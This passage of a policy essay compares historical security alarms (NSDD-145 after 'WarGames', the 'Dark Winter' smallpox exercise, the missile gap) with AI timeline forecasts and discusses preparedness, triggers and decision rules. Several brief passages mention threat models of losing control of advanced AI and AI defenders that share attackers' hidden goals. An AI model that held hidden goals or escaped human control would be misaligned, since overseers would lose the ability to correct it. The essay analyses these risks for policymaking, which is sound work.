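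The dates in the declassified paperwork fit this account. Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff convened a group to rewrite a 1977 directive on telecommunications, according to a CIA routing sheet attached to an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The group first met on 29 August, about twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. The routing sheet does not mention the film, but it records that adding computers significantly changed the directive's scope.

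The film would best explain why the directive covered computers, but they were nearly left out. CIA (1983) correspondence, which runs into February 1984, shows that the agency's deputy director got computers removed from one draft. The NSA then wrote another containing "all the things we were against in the earlier version". If the agencies had seen the directive as the President's response to "WarGames", the CIA would probably have found it harder to remove computers even for a few weeks. A contest between agencies seems to have shaped the text more than the film did.

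The government had also worried about computer security for years, which may be why Vessey could answer so quickly. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999), an internal NSA history, describes a 1972 test in which the attackers seized control of a Defense Intelligence Agency system from a distant terminal. The Defense Department set up a computer security center in January 1981, more than two years before the film. Johnson attributes NSDD-145 to Soviet interception of American communications, security problems at the Moscow embassy, fear of computer break-ins and the exposure of the Walker spy ring. He does not mention the film when discussing the directive.

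Johnson, an official historian, also makes an error in his explanation. He cites John Walker's arrest as a cause of the directive, but Walker was arrested in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed it.

The film probably prompted a president to ask a good question and may have hurried his staff, but it is much less clear that the directive depended on it. Congress was moving in the same direction. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony from Congress's auditing office, found the directive in line with the main recommendations of a House subcommittee.

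The alarm was justified, since outsiders could break into sensitive computers, but the choice of the NSA to run the response was disputed. During drafting, the CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24* questioned whether a military agency should represent the whole government's privacy interests. Many in Congress shared that distrust, and in 1987 a new law returned responsibility for most civilian computer security to the Commerce Department.

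### "Dark Winter" and the smallpox vaccinations

Four nongovernmental organizations sponsored the "Dark Winter" exercise, held at Andrews Air Force Base on 22–23 June 2001. Former senior officials played a National Security Council facing a smallpox attack, with former Senator Sam Nunn as president. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine for 280 million people. According to CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), by the thirteenth day of the scenario there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine was running out.

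Pitt Med, a University of Pittsburgh magazine, reports that the organizers meant to shock influential people in Washington. When players asked what would happen next, Tara O'Toole, one of the designers, projected three million infections and one million deaths. The Center for Health Security, the organizers' successor institution, now states in *Dark Winter* that the inputs used to model the outbreak were fictional.

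Few people paid attention to the exercise until the attacks of 11 September. Lewis Libby, Vice President Cheney's chief of staff, then showed Cheney a video of it, according to the journalist Jane Mayer (WFAE, 2008). Cheney insisted that the National Security Council be briefed on biological attack, and the briefing took place on 20 September. Randall Larsen, who helped design the exercise, said that fall that the vice president had recently asked him what a biological weapon looked like (NNBW, *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism*). These accounts are much better evidence that an exercise reached a senior official than anyone has produced for the AI tabletop exercises.

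#### Two decisions with different evidence

The government bought far more vaccine and also decided to vaccinate people before any attack. *Pitt Med*, the magazine of the university that had just hired O'Toole, says officials ordered new vaccine within a week of her briefing to Cheney, but other sources do not corroborate the timing. Libby told the *Washington Post* that the briefing was dramatic, "but we were well on this road already" (quoted in Scahill, *Germ Boys and Yes Men*). The government's vaccine advisers had indeed issued guidance on smallpox terrorism in June 2001, the month of the exercise, but they judged the risk too low to justify vaccinating people in advance.

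President Bush announced the vaccination program on 13 December 2002, almost 15 months after the briefing. In between, somebody sent anthrax through the mail and the administration began to prepare for war with Iraq, which it suspected of holding smallpox. The National Academies' *Policy Context of Smallpox Preparedness*, part of an expert review of the program, found little information about how top officials had made the decision and does not mention "Dark Winter".

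Cheney reportedly favored widespread vaccination because he doubted that the health department could vaccinate people fast enough after an attack. The players in "Dark Winter" had faced much the same problem, so the exercise may have influenced him. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign that eradicated smallpox and founded one of the centers behind the exercise, took the scenario just as seriously but opposed widespread vaccination because the vaccine was dangerous.

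The size of the program is also hard to trace to the exercise. In June 2002 the chairman of the vaccine advisers suggested vaccinating up to 20,000 people. In July, newspapers reported that the administration was planning for half a million, and in October the advisers adopted the same figure. Their chairman explained that vaccinating about 100 staff at each of 5,100 hospitals would come to roughly that number. Paul Offit, the member who dissented, felt that "the course was already set".

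#### Planned and actual vaccinations

The final policy called for vaccinating about 500,000 members of civilian response teams first, then up to 10 million health and emergency workers, and then members of the public who insisted on it. Officials hoped to finish the first phase in about 30 days, but by the end of 2004 fewer than 40,000 civilians had been vaccinated, under 8% of the first-phase target. PBS (2003) reported that the armed forces, which could order selected personnel to take the vaccine, had vaccinated more than 450,000 of a planned 500,000 people by August 2003.

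Civilian vaccinations ran at 3,000 to 5,000 a week until late March 2003, when two civilians and one member of the military program died of heart attacks soon after vaccination. By the end of April, only a few hundred people a week were being vaccinated. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) explains that later study found no more heart attacks than expected among that many people. *Mass Smallpox Vaccination and Cardiac Deaths, New York City, 1947* (Thorpe, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004) found no increase in cardiac deaths after the city vaccinated more than six million people.

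Heart inflammation was a better-founded worry. It affected about 21 of 37,901 vaccinated civilians (5.5 per 10,000), according to *Concerns over cardiovascular manifestations associated with monkeypox immunization*. The cases were mild and nobody died, though 43% of the patients went to the hospital. *A Prospective Study of the Incidence of Myocarditis/Pericarditis* reports a rate about 7.5 times the normal one among service members receiving the vaccine for the first time.

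The program also took staff away from other work. In a March 2003 survey described in the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, 79% of local health agencies said the program had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. Some delayed childhood immunizations or canceled family planning clinics.

No smallpox attack came, but that doesn't prove the program was a mistake, because sensible precautions against unlikely disasters usually turn out to be unnecessary. It is better to criticize the program based on what officials knew in 2002. The "Dark Winter" exercise began with an attack already under way, so it could show that the country was short of vaccine but gave no evidence of how likely an attack was. Some people still used it as evidence of that likelihood. A Belfer Center commentary cited the exercise, along with a Tom Clancy novel, while arguing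 that the period of greatest danger was only months away.

The evidence about the threat was secret, and Bush said he had no information that an attack was imminent. Nurses and doctors therefore had to weigh a known medical risk against a danger they could not assess. The National Academies thought the government's failure to explain its reasoning was a major cause of the low turnout.

The vaccine purchases look better. The United States had about 300 million doses within a few years, and storing them did not expose anyone to side effects.

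### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. In November, the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts, warned President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union could soon have a dangerous lead in missiles. It proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on lower-priority measures, mostly fallout shelters. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have its first few operational ICBMs by mid-1959 at the latest, 100 about a year later, and 500 a year or two after that.

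The missile estimates were of what Soviet factories could produce if the government gave missiles top priority. Nobody had seen a Soviet plan to build that many. The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts are also conditional, since they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In both cases, a reader who ignores the condition ends up with a more alarming forecast than the forecasters made.

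Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap was real and rejected most of the Gaither proposals. American U-2 spy planes had found little sign of a large Soviet missile force, but they had photographed only part of the country, and he could not cite the secret flights in public. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the alarm by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won the presidency.

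Reconnaissance satellites settled the question of whether the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in missiles. The first successful one returned its film in August 1960, and by September 1961 the US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four in operation, fewer than the United States had.

By then the build-up was under way. In March 1961, Kennedy had asked Congress for money to speed up the Polaris submarine missile and to expand production capacity for the land-based Minuteman. A month earlier, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters that he saw no missile gap, and the White House had quickly disowned the remark. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines.

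The false estimate does not explain the whole build-up. Work on American ICBMs and on Polaris had begun before Sputnik, the Air Force wanted far more than 1,000 Minutemen, and the build-up continued after satellite photographs showed that there was no gap. There is better evidence that the alarm led the government to accelerate the build-up than that it determined the final size of the force. McNamara admitted in a 1967 speech that better information about Soviet plans would have led to a smaller American arsenal. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 ICBMs, which many historians think it built partly in response to the American ones.

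### Useful alarms and costly ones

The vaccine stockpile and the vaccinations were both responses to the same alarm, so comparing the four responses makes more sense than comparing the three cases.

| Response | Could officials check the premise? | Could they undo the response? | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSDD-145 | Yes, by trying to break into computers | Yes, Congress largely did so in three years | The NSA, which wrote the draft |
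| Vaccine stockpile | They could check the shortage but not the threat | They could stop buying, though not recover the money | Vaccine makers and biodefense specialists |
| Smallpox vaccinations | Not reliably | They could stop, but not reverse side effects | Possibly advocates of war with Iraq, as some health workers suspected |
| Missile build-up | Not until the satellites flew | Only slowly, and not the Soviet reaction | The Air Force, its contractors, Kennedy's campaign and Khrushchev |

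Checking the premise helped most when it came before the main commitment. Vessey confirmed the danger in "WarGames" in a week. Satellites did not disprove the missile gap until 1961, and by then Congress, the Air Force and the manufacturers all had plans that depended on more missiles. The government paid for the satellites because it was uncertain about Soviet forces, and they would have been worth the money whether or not the gap existed.

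The last column doesn't reliably show who was right. The Air Force generally gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The low estimates were closer to the truth, but they also served the Army's and Navy's interests. The NSA gained authority from a warning that was correct. When a source stands to gain from a warning, that is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the warning is false.

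The three cases are also all famous, American and about national security. Historians rarely write about exercises that officials forgot or rightly ignored. Anyone sorting the responses into useful and costly today already knows what happened, and four responses are too few to separate the effect of checking the premise from the effect of choosing a reversible response. A fairer test would have people rate the premise and proposed response of every exercise that one agency ran over a decade, without knowing the outcomes. The cases support only the more modest claim that a scenario may be right about a weakness and still provide no evidence about how soon anyone will exploit it.

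AI differs from all three cases in ways that mostly make the problem harder. Satellites could count launchers, but governments have no similarly direct way to observe a model's goals. Other premises are easier to check, and companies can measure how much AI speeds up their research. METR's estimate for Anthropic was still very uncertain, though, and a government would need the companies' internal data to improve on that estimate.

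Governments may also have less time to correct a mistaken forecast about AI. Almost four years passed between the 1957 missile estimate and its correction. In "AI 2027", AI goes from superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months.

Some AI measures are easy to undo. A company that delays a training run may lose part of its lead, but it can still start the run later. It cannot recall a model once it has released it for anyone to download. The "Manhattan Project-like" program that a congressional commission recommended in 2024 would be more like the missile build-up, because its contracts and a rival's reaction could continue after the estimate that justified the program had been abandoned.

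A false alarm about a rival could also do more harm now than it did in 1961. Building the extra Minuteman missiles wasted money and probably provoked the Soviet Union, but the missiles were never fired in war. If people can lose control of advanced AI, a government that rushed to close an imaginary gap would hasten that danger by building its own systems.

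## Setting priorities when the forecasts may be wrong

Officials have to set priorities while experts still disagree about whether or when AI will transform the world. They may act too late if they wait for proof, but acting on a forecast could mean responding to an exaggerated threat, as the United States did when it feared a missile gap with the Soviet Union. Better forecasting won't resolve this soon, since even well-informed forecasters moved their predicted dates by years during 2025 and 2026.

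### The case for planning around short timelines

People can support early preparation without believing that superintelligence will arrive next year. They need only think that there is a meaningful chance it will come soon, that the loss would be very large if governments weren't ready, and that preparing would take longer than the warning allows. The AI Futures Project thinks companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and that an unrestrained race to do so could end in human extinction or permanent rule by a tiny group. Someone who gives such an outcome even a 5% chance could reasonably put it ahead of smaller harms that are certain.

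Preparation time is the easiest part of the argument to check. A US federal rule can take two to three years from proposal to final form, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows to between 11 and 35 times its starting value in that time. Congress can move faster in an emergency. In March 2020, it negotiated and passed the CARES Act, a Covid relief law, in little more than a week. But a government can send out money more quickly than it can recruit and train inspectors who understand AI models.

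Clear evidence may also come too late to act on. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites the economist Tyler Cowen's description, on 3 March 2020, of the debate about Covid. "Growthers" extrapolated the rising number of cases and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely because most of the world changes slowly most of the time. Their rule is usually a good one, but in this case proof would come only after the virus had spread.

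Critics could answer that Covid is a convenient example and that many scares came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. The AI Futures Project accepts this and asks only that officials act on their best estimate and not treat uncertainty as evidence of safety. That is a fair request, but officials would still have to decide how much to spend.

AI might give less warning than a virus. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the research center CSET held on automated AI research. Participants disagreed about how that research works, so they could draw opposite conclusions from the same new data. CSET therefore warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

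People who want AI to develop quickly have their own reason to prepare. Egan and colleagues point out that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, fears that an unprepared government would respond to an AI crisis with crude measures, such as a broad ban on new data centers.

Very short timelines, however, weaken the case for preparations that take years. If AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, many of the institutions that Sarma and colleagues recommend in their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting would not be ready. A three-year program to train inspectors would be of little use in a crisis next year. An official who takes short timelines seriously should start with tasks that take months, such as settling who has the authority to halt the release of a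 dangerous model.

### The case against letting scenarios set the agenda

Officials have limited time and money, and AI already harms people. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but recommends addressing more urgent harms first. The AI Futures Project disputes the idea that catastrophic risk has crowded out other concerns. By its count, papers at major AI conferences on subjects such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. It also estimates that Microsoft alone employs over 400 researchers on bias, privacy and fairness, while all companies together employ perhaps 125 on alignment and extinction risk.

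The second figure is a rough extrapolation from a 2022 estimate. Both figures describe researchers, so they don't measure how ministers and legislators spend their time. The record from Congress also gives the complaint little support, since members spent much of the June 2025 House hearing on chips, jobs and espionage.

The danger of concentrated power is harder to dismiss. If officials believe that a few companies are about to build a decisive weapon, they will be tempted to let security agencies control those companies. Even in the better ending of "AI 2027", ten to twenty executives and officials end up in charge of superintelligence. Ordinary regulation can also help the largest companies, because they can afford compliance costs that would ruin a start-up.

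Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, develop this objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what other people might do with their products, or bypasses the legislature. They accept that such measures are sometimes right but want stronger justification for each of these features.

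They also expect the restrictions to grow. Inspectors can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous capability scarce might begin by testing new models, then ban the release of downloadable ones, and finally control what researchers may publish. In the 1990s, the American government restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch later undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The American surveillance powers that followed a wave of terrorism with dynamite lasted much longer.

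A third risk is fitting policy to one story. Lifland told AXRP that a vaguer account is more likely to be true, but that he and his co-authors thought it valuable to work through specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones. Readers can forget that added detail makes a scenario less likely. In "AI 2027", a single oversight committee can decide whether to stop because one American company is well ahead, but no American company had such a lead in 2026. A government that had planned around one committee and one company would have had no way to stop the second company from continuing.

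Sarma and colleagues raise a more general problem. If the possible loss is large enough, a small chance of preventing it can justify almost any expense. The losses from excessive caution are also less visible than a disaster, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and the case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, less than two weeks after "AI 2027" appeared. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to change society over decades, because organizations take a long time to redesign their work around a new technology. They worry less about a machine takeover than about people using AI to entrench inequality, spy on citizens and weaken democracy.

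Narayanan and Kapoor argue that officials face a dilemma because a defense against one possible future can make another worse. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence. If AI is a normal technology, the same policy concentrates power and leaves many users dependent on one model with the same flaws. Releasing models openly has the opposite effects. A compromise doesn't help much, since a partly open model can still escape its developer's control.

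They recommend resilience, meaning action taken before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. Most of their proposals are "no regret" policies, which they think would help however AI develops. Examples include protecting a free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring companies to report serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers and building early-warning systems. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA would also make a biological attack harder, whether or not the attacker used AI.

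Narayanan and Kapoor treat another set of proposals, open model releases and competing regulators, more cautiously. These would spread power if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would go ahead with them for now and prepare to change course. A government may struggle to do that quickly, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

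#### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual way of weighing a catastrophe, multiplying its probability by the harm it would do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn against "the false comfort of prediction". An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards in the deck. For an AI catastrophe, there are no comparable past cases and no precise model, so estimates of its probability vary by a factor of ten or more.

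The AI Futures Project replies that the same is true of dangers that governments already take seriously. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the middle half of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 between 16% and 40%. In another exercise, two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold. Narayanan and Kapoor also list the erosion of social trust among the harms to plan for, although nobody has a precise model of how AI will affect it.

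This reply works against the rule that officials should ignore any risk they can't measure. It works less well against the narrower point that a forecast of 10% shouldn't carry the same authority as an insurer's figure, especially when the government uses the forecast to restrict what people may do. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials need stronger grounds to ban a product than to hire experts.

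Resilience works only if society survives the first failure and learns from it. The AI Futures Project argues that if the AI systems guarding a network share the hidden goals of those attacking it, there is no defense left to strengthen. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience also takes new laws, steady funding and cooperation among many agencies, none of which Washington is good at, and that a president can restrict a company much more easily.

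#### What both groups would do now

In November 2025, both groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that alignment remained unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. They wanted companies to disclose their safety measures, outside auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to build their own expertise. They also agreed that a company should never be able to automate AI research in secret, whether or not this would lead to superintelligence.

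Their shared forecasts have held up less well. Both groups thought strong AGI, defined as AI able to do virtually everything at least as well as top humans, would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Lifland and his colleagues thought there was a substantial chance that AI would reach that level before 2028. Both groups had also expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make that expectation look far too cautious.

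The policies hold up better because they never depended on those dates. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies", and both groups recommend transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action on any of these measures. Disagreement between the two groups can't explain that inaction, since both support the measures.

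### Who funds the arguments

The AI Futures Project (2025) reported receiving $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on global catastrophic risks, and $3.05 million from private donors. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), 86% of the roughly $34 million the fund gave out that year went to AI. The money needn't have changed anyone's mind, because funders can choose people who already share their concerns. But this selection affects which scenarios officials get to read, since a researcher who expects AI to have modest effects has less chance of finding a donor to pay for a detailed scenario.

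Skeptics have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing a book on their thesis, which a sudden leap in AI would undermine. Start-up investors gain if officials think the warnings are exaggerated. AI companies can benefit from both arguments, because the promise of AGI attracts investment and doubts about the danger discourage regulation. Security agencies and government testing bodies would get larger budgets if Congress became alarmed.

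Thomas Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt helped write both "AI 2040: Plan A" and *When AI Builds AI*, so officials shouldn't count the two as independent warnings. Sarma and colleagues thanked both Kokotajlo and Narayanan for feedback, which gives some protection against a one-sided review. They also disclosed that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, under human direction and with human fact-checking. The three companies' products therefore drafted most of the advice on how governments should prepare for such products, though nothing suggests that this distorted the conclusions.

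Concessions that an author would rather not make are more informative than a list of donors. In 2025, "AI 2027" pushed back its forecast dates, although the change was embarrassing and weakened its title. Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged, in a passage reprinted in Asterisk, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI starts to improve itself.

### An example with numbers

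A simple calculation shows how much of the dispute is about probability and how much is about the size of the losses. Suppose a government can ignore advanced AI, prepare for it, or commit now to slowing it down, and that AI will arrive either quickly or slowly. The losses below are invented. Regret is the loss from a choice minus the loss from the best choice in the same future.

| Choice | Loss if AI arrives fast | Loss if AI arrives slowly | Largest regret |
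|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Prepare | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| Commit to a slowdown | 20 | 30 | 30 |

If *p* is the probability of fast arrival, the expected loss is 100*p* for ignoring AI, 5 + 35*p* for preparing and 30 − 10*p* for a slowdown. Preparing has a lower expected loss than ignoring AI when *p* is above 5/65, or about 8%, and a lower one than a slowdown when *p* is below 25/45, or about 56%. An official who puts the chance at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 50% should therefore both choose to prepare, and they don't need to agree on the date first.

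Officials who don't trust any probability can compare regrets, meaning how much worse each choice could turn out than the best one. If AI arrives fast, the worst choice is to ignore it, which loses 80 more than the best choice. If AI arrives slowly, the worst choice is a slowdown, which loses 30 more. Preparing is never more than 20 worse than the best choice, so it has the smallest maximum regret. This method partly avoids Narayanan and Kapoor's objection because it uses no probabilities, but officials must still estimate the losses, which Narayanan and Kapoor think are just as uncertain. It also gives a one-in-a-million future the same weight as a likely one.

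Changing the losses can change the answer.

| Change to the example | Preparing has the lowest expected loss when *p* is | Choice with the smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8–56% | Prepare |
| Preparation works less well: it costs 70 if AI arrives fast | 14–33% | Slowdown |
| Every loss from fast arrival is ten times larger | 0.8–11% | Slowdown |
| The slowdown fails: it costs 60 if AI arrives fast | Above 8% | Prepare |
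| Preparation is expensive: it costs 25 if AI arrives slowly | Never | Prepare |

Multiplying the losses from fast arrival by ten roughly represents the view that extinction is a real possibility. A slowdown then has the lowest expected loss if the chance of fast arrival exceeds 11%. Narayanan and Kapoor are suspicious of this arithmetic because the conclusion depends on one very large number that nobody can check. They think attempts to restrict AI could make a catastrophe more likely. That view is closer to the case where the slowdown fails, and with the losses in that case, a slowdown is never the best choice. The two groups could therefore agree on the chance of fast arrival and still recommend different policies.

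In the last case, the two decision rules give different answers. Minimizing expected loss means ignoring AI when *p* is below 27% and choosing a slowdown when it is higher, while preparing still has the smallest maximum regret. The case for preparation therefore depends on keeping its burdens small, and criteria from the Institute for Progress would help with this. The institute wants early measures to target only serious and irreversible harms, interfere as little as possible with the use of existing AI, and bring some benefit even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It would also avoid penalizing cautious companies or creating a regulator that a later government could easily misuse.

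The example leaves out one of the main benefits of preparation, that it can make a later slowdown possible. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for building government capacity now, centers on preserving such choices. Its first assumption is that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, so supporters need not agree on a particular year. However, keeping these options open is useful only if someone knows when to use them.

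### Using forecasts without betting on a date

Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts as military planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. Planners prepare for the war without first agreeing on how likely it is. They pick contingencies that are plausible, would matter a great deal and lack a good plan, then work out what each would require. A department would do the same for a future in which AI automates research by 2028, and for slower ones. Sarma and colleagues add that planning for an inconvenient scenario often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

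One proposal is to base different policies on different evidence. Security measures would depend on what a model can do in testing, before companies release it, and would assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research would continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for displaced workers could wait for signs of displacement, but governments would have to start building the systems to deliver it now, because that takes years.

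The review also recommends conditional questions, which ask how an outcome would change under different policies. For example, forecasters might estimate a 10% chance that a foreign state steals a leading AI model by the end of 2027 if companies meet a particular security standard, and a 25% chance if they don't. A minister could then compare the cost of the standard with a reduction of 15 percentage points in the risk of theft, which a single overall forecast of 20% wouldn't allow.

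But conditional forecasts are easy to misread. Governments tend to tighten security when they see more spying, so forecasters might give a higher chance of theft if the standard is adopted, even if it works. To avoid this, question writers should tell forecasters to assume that the government adopts the standard for a reason unrelated to spying. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because the government will either adopt the standard or not, and only the forecast for the choice it makes can be checked.

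#### Have the triggers already passed?

A trigger is an observable event that officials agree in advance will signal them to act or reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest one trigger for when AI completes multi-week software projects without human help, and another for when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. If either happened, they would expect planners to revise any assumption that AGI is far off.

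On trend alone, AI would come close to the software trigger by the end of 2026 but not reach it. In February, METR measured AI completing 12-hour software tasks in half of attempts. If that length doubled every seven months, it would reach about 32 hours in December. If it doubled every four months, the rate Kokotajlo adopted in April, it would reach about 68 hours, still short of the 80 hours in two working weeks. The trigger's wording matters as much as the trend. If an AI agent finishes three months' worth of programming while one engineer supervises, it meets the trigger only if "without human help" allows supervision. Officials would also have to decide whether success in half of attempts is enough.

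The research trigger is even less clear, because "more than half" could refer to tasks, working hours, lines of code or decisions. A company could truthfully report that AI writes nine-tenths of its code but leads only a quarter of its research. METR's November estimate for Anthropic measures the speed of the company's overall progress, which is different from any of these. By early December, the public evidence showed AI's share rising quickly but did not show that it had passed half at any company. A government that reviewed the share once a year could easily miss the point at which it passed half.

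Other parts of the review went out of date within months. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI was well below expert level on FrontierMath and had limited ability to carry out complex security operations by itself. By September, new FrontierMath scores and the July hacking by OpenAI's agents had made both statements outdated.

### Who would measure a trigger

AI companies are best placed to see how much of their research AI does, but each has reasons not to report it, since a high figure could invite regulation or help a competitor. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies agree on common measures, perhaps with government help, so that no company suffers for being open. For now, according to CSET, the public depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information" from the companies.

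No single measure would be enough to track the automation of AI research and development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes several, including how researchers spend their time and how much of a company's research budget goes to capital instead of labor. If researchers stopped writing code and spent their days reviewing code written by AI, for example, the first measure would show the change before a new model reached the public. Companies could share the more sensitive figures only with governments or outside auditors.

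Independent groups can check some of the claims, though they too need money and access. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and a smaller grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports the AI Futures Project. Epoch AI's findings have not always followed its donors' concerns. In August, its tests showed no recent speed-up in AI progress, while Anthropic's own tests suggested one. Sarma and colleagues describe a more troubling arrangement, in which OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only when OpenAI announced a model's results.

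A public body could reduce this dependence. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, at least $84 million a year and a direct channel to senior officials. Even a well-funded CAISI would need access to companies' unreleased internal models, because companies use those models to do the research.

### When a trigger passes and nobody acts

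Sarma and colleagues warn against turning their indicators into automatic "trip wires". AI had already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and policy barely changed. Officials can't foresee the circumstances in which a model will cross a threshold, so a response written in advance may not fit those circumstances. But if a trigger commits nobody to anything, officials can dismiss it by arguing that the test was flawed or the threshold too low. They can then set a higher threshold and make the same argument a year later.

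Suppose that in the earlier example the chance of fast arrival is 30%, so that preparing has an expected loss of 15.5. A reliable trigger would let the government switch to a slowdown in time, reducing the loss from fast arrival from 40 to 25 (20 for the slowdown and 5 for the preparation). The expected loss would then fall to 11. If the government ignores the trigger half the time, the expected loss is about 13. False alarms are more damaging. If the government always acts on the trigger, but it also goes off in one slow future in five, the expected loss is 15.2, only slightly less than the 15.5 with no trigger.

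These numbers are a reason to keep first responses small. Egan and colleagues propose that Congress require a detailed report when particular issues arise, which would be a small burden after a false alarm and would make it harder for an agency to stay silent after a real one. They also want officials to write playbooks that set out who can do what under existing law. When they reviewed the administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, they found no mechanism for changing policy quickly after a model crossed a critical threshold. The unsigned order of spring 2026 showed the effect of that gap, since officials began drafting it only after Anthropic had revealed Mythos. A playbook could not have forced the president to act, but officials would have had much of the argument earlier and under less pressure.

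Playbooks could also answer part of Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to emergency rule. A president who declares a national emergency can draw on more than 130 legal powers, few of which Congress wrote with AI in mind. If legislators agreed beforehand on a narrower response, with an end date and a right of appeal, the president would have less reason to use the broader powers. A useful rule would require the government either to take the planned step or to explain publicly, within a fixed time, why it had not.

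International triggers would be harder to manage. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its new dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for a rapid rise in AI capability. Each government would need a way to tell whether the other's companies had crossed the threshold. If American companies crossed it first and the US government did nothing, China would have little reason to restrain its own companies.
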